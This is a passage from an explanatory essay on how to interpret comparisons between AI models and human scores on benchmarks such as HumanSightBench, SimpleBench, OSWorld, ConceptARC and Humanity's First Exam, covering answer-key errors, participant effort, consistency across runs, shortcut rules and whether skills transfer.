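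Items that nearly everyone solves but models miss are the most useful for interpreting a higher human score. Items that both miss are more likely to have a faulty answer key, especially if people and models give the same "wrong" answer.

HumanSightBench has many useful items, which people answer correctly and models get wrong. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people, working independently, all got it right. In an earlier round of testing, all eight models got 461 of the resulting 2,876 items wrong on all three tries. If eight models with the paper's current scores made unrelated mistakes, they would all get only about 15 items wrong. This comparison is rough because the two sets of models aren't identical, but the models clearly share weaknesses.

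The shared failures were also concentrated in certain skills. All eight models missed the same 61.8% of counting questions, compared with 16.0% of questions across the whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's current overall score is 65.6%, but its scores on individual skills range from 27.5% on counting to 92.6% on recognizing grids.

Individual questions can show what kind of difficulty is involved. One asks how many rings in a picture have exactly the same color as a marked ring. The answer is 106, and the models' answers ranged from 16 to 171. A person can answer correctly by zooming in and counting patiently, which the annotators were allowed to do. The question is easy in that it needs no special knowledge, but a person who had to answer at a glance would fail too. It may test keeping track of a long count more than seeing colors.

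Three correct answers also don't prove that nearly everyone can solve an item. If only 70% of people would solve it, there is a 34% chance that three randomly chosen people all succeed. The Wilson interval for three out of three runs from 44% to 100%, while for twenty out of twenty it starts at 84%. HSS has one human answer per task, so it can't be used to identify items that nearly everyone can solve. A researcher could pick the few dozen tasks that models miss most consistently and give only those to twenty new people.

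Another HumanSightBench item asks for the text in a comic-style speech bubble. The bubble contains the meaningless word "cirto", but four leading models read it as "grito", Spanish for "shout", on every try. Su and colleagues suggest that the models substituted an expected word for the printed one, but caution that such examples don't establish the cause of the error or how common it is. To test this explanation, a researcher could print other made-up words in the same bubble, and print "cirto" in the same lettering on a plain background. If the models read "cirto" correctly on the plain background but still turn made-up words in the bubble into real ones, the explanation is likely right. If they misread "cirto" in both places, the lettering is a more likely cause.

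## What does it show when a model matches or beats the human score?

Suppose a newer model takes the test about cups on a table and gets 190 of the 200 questions right (95%), while the five people averaged 186 (93%). The model did slightly better than these five people on these photographs, scored with this answer key. The earlier model's 62% could then no longer support the argument that models can't count cups.

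The score doesn't establish that the model counts the way people do, that it is as dependable as a person, that it would also beat other people or people who tried harder, or that it could count the cups in a real kitchen. A model can score low despite having an ability, or score high without the ability that the test's name suggests.

### SimpleBench and OSWorld

SimpleBench is a text-only test with more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and trick wording, which should require only high-school knowledge. Nine people set the human score of 83.7%. The benchmark's makers used to state on its website that people did better than every tested model, including the best one, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. That is a gap of 1.8 points, or about four questions. The makers have since crossed out that statement, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the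 site's subtitle about everyday human reasoning.

OSWorld (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can use a computer, with 369 tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The model receives screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, and a program checks whether the task is done. The human score comes from computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or used the software before. They completed 72.36% of the tasks and typically took about two minutes on each.

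In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% and surpassed human performance. Its lead was about ten tasks, and the two scores come from different versions of the test. The students who provided the human score took the original OSWorld, while GPT-5.4 was tested on OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision in which the benchmark's makers repaired faulty tasks and checking programs. Some of the students' failures may have come from faults that were later fixed, so students might do better on the new version.

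### Other people, or people who try harder

A lead of a few questions over a small group is weak evidence that a model would outscore other people. Replacing one of SimpleBench's nine participants with someone who scored 20 points higher would have raised the human average by 2.2 points, more than the gap between Claude Fable and the human score.

The bigger issue with OSWorld is the human participants' experience. Someone who edits photographs in GIMP every day would surely complete more of the GIMP tasks than a student who had never opened the program. GPT-5.4's score therefore shows that it does about as well as capable beginners. An employer who wants to know whether a model could take over an experienced employee's work would need to test that employee.

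Effort can matter as much as experience. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) recruited 482 people through Mechanical Turk and Prolific to solve colored-grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI. Most of them got 17 puzzles each, including two for practice and three very simple ones as attention checks. People had three guesses per puzzle and had to describe their solution whenever they solved one.

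The researchers excluded 55 people, all from Mechanical Turk, for empty or nonsensical descriptions such as "Nice", and another 12 for failing at least two of the very simple puzzles. Pretending to fail a puzzle was always faster than solving it, so people in a hurry had a reason not to try. The remaining 415 people averaged about 91%.

If the 67 excluded people had averaged 40%, for example, including them would have lowered the human score to about 84%. A model that scored 87% would then beat the human score, even though it did worse than the people who were trying. Some benchmarks don't check for careless participants, so a model may beat their human score partly because some of the people didn't try.

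Scores on trick questions depend especially on effort, because a hurried reader falls for the trick. SimpleBench also tried a prompt engineered to raise models' scores on the benchmark. Comparable help for people would be a bonus for each correct answer or a warning that many questions contain a trick. Either would probably raise the human score by at least the few points that now matter in the comparison with models.

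### Why careful people stay below 100%

People who know how to solve every question still rarely score 100%, partly because they make careless mistakes and partly because the answer key has errors. Suppose the key to the cup test is wrong for six of the 200 questions. Someone who counts perfectly will score 97%. If people also make careless mistakes on one question in 25, their average falls to about 93%, which matches the human score in the example. The model's 95% might then mean only that it makes fewer careless mistakes.

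Whether the model's lower error rate counts as a real advantage depends on what the model is for. A company with 10,000 photographs to process would welcome fewer errors, whatever the reason for them. A psychologist could not tell from the score whether the model sees better than people, because the people could see the cups well but lost concentration.

Near the top of the scale, a higher score can be a bad sign. A model that scored 99% on the 200 cup questions would have matched the key on 198 of them, but the key is correct for only 194, so the model must have given the key's wrong answer at least four times. Perhaps it missed the same half-hidden cups as the person who wrote the key, or its training data included the answers.

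Researchers can distinguish careless mistakes from errors in the answer key by asking people again about the questions they missed, without revealing the official answer. If people now give the official answer, their first answer was probably a careless mistake. If several people stand by their first answer to a question, researchers should check the key.

In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave people questions from ten existing AI benchmarks and found many on which people disagreed with the official answer. Some of these disagreements reveal mistakes in the official answers. Others arise because the question has no single right answer, which is common when a benchmark asks what someone in a story feels or whether a remark is rude.

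On questions of that second kind, a model can beat people without knowing more than they do. Suppose 60% of people find a remark polite, 40% find it rude, and the answer key lists "polite" as correct. People will average 60% on this question, while a model that picks the majority view will score 100%. If the aim is to test whether the model understands how people react, a better answer would be that opinions are divided. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing models with the whole range of human answers, and letting people express uncertainty instead of making them choose one option.

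### Right once or right every time

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. SimpleBench reports the average of five runs. A model that averages 84% might answer the same 84% of the questions correctly in every run. Or it might have an 84% chance of answering each question correctly in each run, and would then get only about 42% of them right in all five. The first model is much easier to work with, because its users can learn which questions not to give it.

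Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures this consistency. Its simple prompts come in 136 families of four, each made of one original question and three variations. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% under this stricter rule.

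The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 97.8% right on single tries and 92.4% under the strict rule. If its mistakes had been spread randomly over the prompts, it would have passed only about 70% of the families (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70), so they must be concentrated in a few families. Kelly and colleagues also report that the top five models could solve every family when one success in four tries was enough, so these models seem to have the necessary abilities but don't use them reliably. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual mistakes than with mistakes in text and symbols.

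According to Faisal, four human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the original questions. Models scored 96% to 98% under the same easier rule, so the human figure doesn't show that people are more reliable than models on these simple questions.

The models outscored the raters even though the choice of questions favored people. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least three of the four raters got it right and at least one of five earlier models failed it at least once in four attempts. The comparison is still rough, because there were only four raters and they answered only the original questions, while the models also answered the variations.

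How people would do under the strict rule depends on why they make mistakes:

| Why people miss 9.2% of the questions | Four variations, one try each | Four variations, four tries each |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips, unrelated to one another | 68% | 21% |
| Some families that a person always gets wrong | 91% | 91% |

The human score is probably somewhere between these rows, so people might do far worse than the models' 85.8% or slightly better. Asking people the same question four times would be awkward because they would remember their earlier answers. A more practical test would give them each of the four variations once, mixed in with other questions, and also score the models on one try per variation.

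Consistency matters most when a model has to complete many steps without help. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, points out that small error rates add up. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time has less than an even chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake. By the same arithmetic, a person who gets each step right 90.8% of the time would have less than an even chance of completing eight. Office workers manage longer tasks because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. A benchmark of separate questions doesn't measure how well people or models do that.

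### The same score from different mistakes

Two people who each miss 20 of the 200 cup questions get the same score, even if they missed completely different ones. To find out whether the same questions are difficult for a model and for people, researchers have to compare their answers question by question.

In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) combined six tests of chart reading into a set of 851 questions. They then calculated the correlation, across questions, between the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's ten attempts that were correct.

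No model can be expected to reach a perfect correlation of 1, because the human results vary partly by chance. Verma and colleagues divided the people into two random halves and measured how well one half's results matched the other's, with a correction for the smaller groups. This "noise ceiling", the closest match that a model could reasonably achieve, was 0.89 or higher on all six tests. The most accurate of the eight models, GPT-4V, reached 0.21 to 0.55, depending on the test.

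On one test, VLAT, GPT-4V scored about 12 points below people, a gap that might be due to chance. But its correlation with people was only 0.38, compared with a noise ceiling of about 1. GPT-4V was therefore fairly close to people in accuracy, but different questions were hard for it. People did better on most kinds of chart, but GPT-4V scored higher on a few, for example on multiple-choice questions about bubble charts.

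A model can also match people on questions that people find hard without being good at them. Another of the six tests, CALVI, has 15 ordinary charts and 45 misleading ones, such as charts with a scale that runs in an unusual direction. When only readable answers are counted, a small model called Pix2Struct scored within one point of people on the misleading charts but 42 points below them on the ordinary ones. The first figure is very uncertain, and the model may be anywhere from 28 points worse than people to 22 points better. Still, a study that tested only the misleading charts might have reported a tie.

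The models in this study are old. Verma and colleagues note that newer ones, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, solve many complex chart problems, but consider it unclear whether they do so the way people do. Finding out will require harder questions, because a model that gets nearly everything right makes too few mistakes to compare with people's.

If someone only wants correct answers, mistakes that people rarely make may not matter. They can even help, because a person who checks the model's work is less likely to make them too. But people often check the answers that look difficult to them. If a model fails on charts that its supervisor finds easy, the supervisor will check the wrong ones.

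### Rules that fit by accident

Researchers can also ask people and models to explain their answers. Suppose the intended rule of a ConceptARC puzzle is "keep the tallest object", and a model receives the grids as text, with each color written as a number. If the tallest object in every example also has the highest color number, "keep the object with the highest number" fits the examples equally well and may also give the correct answer on the test grid.

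Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They gave models the ConceptARC puzzles as text or as pictures and asked for both the finished grid and the rule. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, a different rule that also fit the examples, or wrong. They judged the descriptions people had given in the 2023 study the same way.

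With text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules were more often shortcuts, so accuracy alone overstated how well they found the intended idea. With pictures, the models' accuracy fell sharply, but in many cases they still stated the intended rule and then failed to draw the correct grid. Judging them by the grids alone would underestimate how often they understood the puzzle.

This evidence has two weaknesses. People described their rule only after solving a puzzle, so the 2023 study has no record of the rules they had in mind when they failed. A stated rule may also differ from how the person or model solved the puzzle. For example, someone may see the answer at a glance and make up an explanation afterwards. New test grids in which the tallest object has a low color number would provide better evidence, because the two rules would lead to different answers.

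### Does the skill carry over?

Some programs exceeded human accuracy on RAVEN, a collection of automatically generated puzzles resembling those in IQ tests. Moskvichev and colleagues describe earlier work in which they gave these programs variations on the same concepts. The results indicated that the programs had not learned the concepts in a general form.

ConceptARC is designed around this approach. It has ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "copy" or "inside and outside", and each puzzle has three test grids. The puzzles for a concept use it in very different ways, so a solver who does well on all of them probably understands it. The table shows results for people, the two best programs from the first ARC-AGI competition in 2020, and GPT-4, which received the puzzles as text.

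| Concept | People | First-place program | Second-place program | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top and bottom, 2D | 95% | 60% | 57% | 23% |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93% | 50% | 3% | 20% |
| Extend to boundary | 93% | 77% | 47% | 7% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 27% | 23% |

People's scores hardly differ between these concepts, so their score for telling top from bottom in two dimensions would have predicted their score in three. The second-place program scored 57% in two dimensions but 3% in three, so its first score would have been a very poor predictor of its second. The first-place program searched for a solution by combining 142 ready-made grid operations, and these operations may suit some concepts much better than others.

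Newer models do far better on these puzzles, but researchers can still use the method to find out what a high score means. For the model that scored 95% on the cup test, they could replace the cups with glasses, photograph the table from above, or use drawings. If the model still scored about 95%, it would very likely be able to count objects on tables in general. If its score dropped to 70%, its lead over people would apply only to the original kind of photograph. People should take the new versions too, in case some are simply harder.

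Readers easily overestimate how far a model's skill extends because they assume its abilities go together as a person's do. A person who can recognize hundreds of objects can normally also see where one shape ends and another begins. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how researchers gave vision-language models tests designed to detect visual problems in people. The models had trouble with basic tasks such as separating two overlapping shapes. Katherine Storrs, one of the researchers, calls this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human".

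Storrs suggests the cause may be the models' training data, which name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. If this is right, a model could beat people at naming what is in a picture and still be a poor choice for checking whether two parts in a technical drawing touch. Developers could also reduce the weakness with better training data, so a newer model would need a new test.

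### Passing for a person

A model can also match people in a different sense, by giving answers that nobody can distinguish from theirs. In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on an article in *Science* which argues that, although researchers largely gave up this test years ago, its focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussions of AI. The article calls for moving away from asking whether a system can imitate, match or replace a person.

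*Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) measured how well AI systems imitate people, using answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. The language tasks were describing images, associating words and holding a conversation. The vision tasks were estimating colors, detecting objects and predicting where people would look. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges then tried to tell whether answers came from a person or a machine.

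A machine succeeds in such a test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. If they have two options, they should be right only half the time, as they would be by guessing. The correct answer isn't always the most convincing one. Asked to list the objects in a photograph of an office, a person might mention a desk, a laptop and a coffee cup. A program that also listed all 43 books on the shelf would score higher for accuracy, but judges would recognize it as a machine.

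Researchers found that AI systems were close to passing as human. This may partly be because the human judges missed detectable differences, since even simple AI judges were better at telling AI systems from people. How well a system imitated people had little to do with its score on standard performance measures. A model could therefore beat the human score on an object-detection benchmark and still be easy to recognize as a machine.
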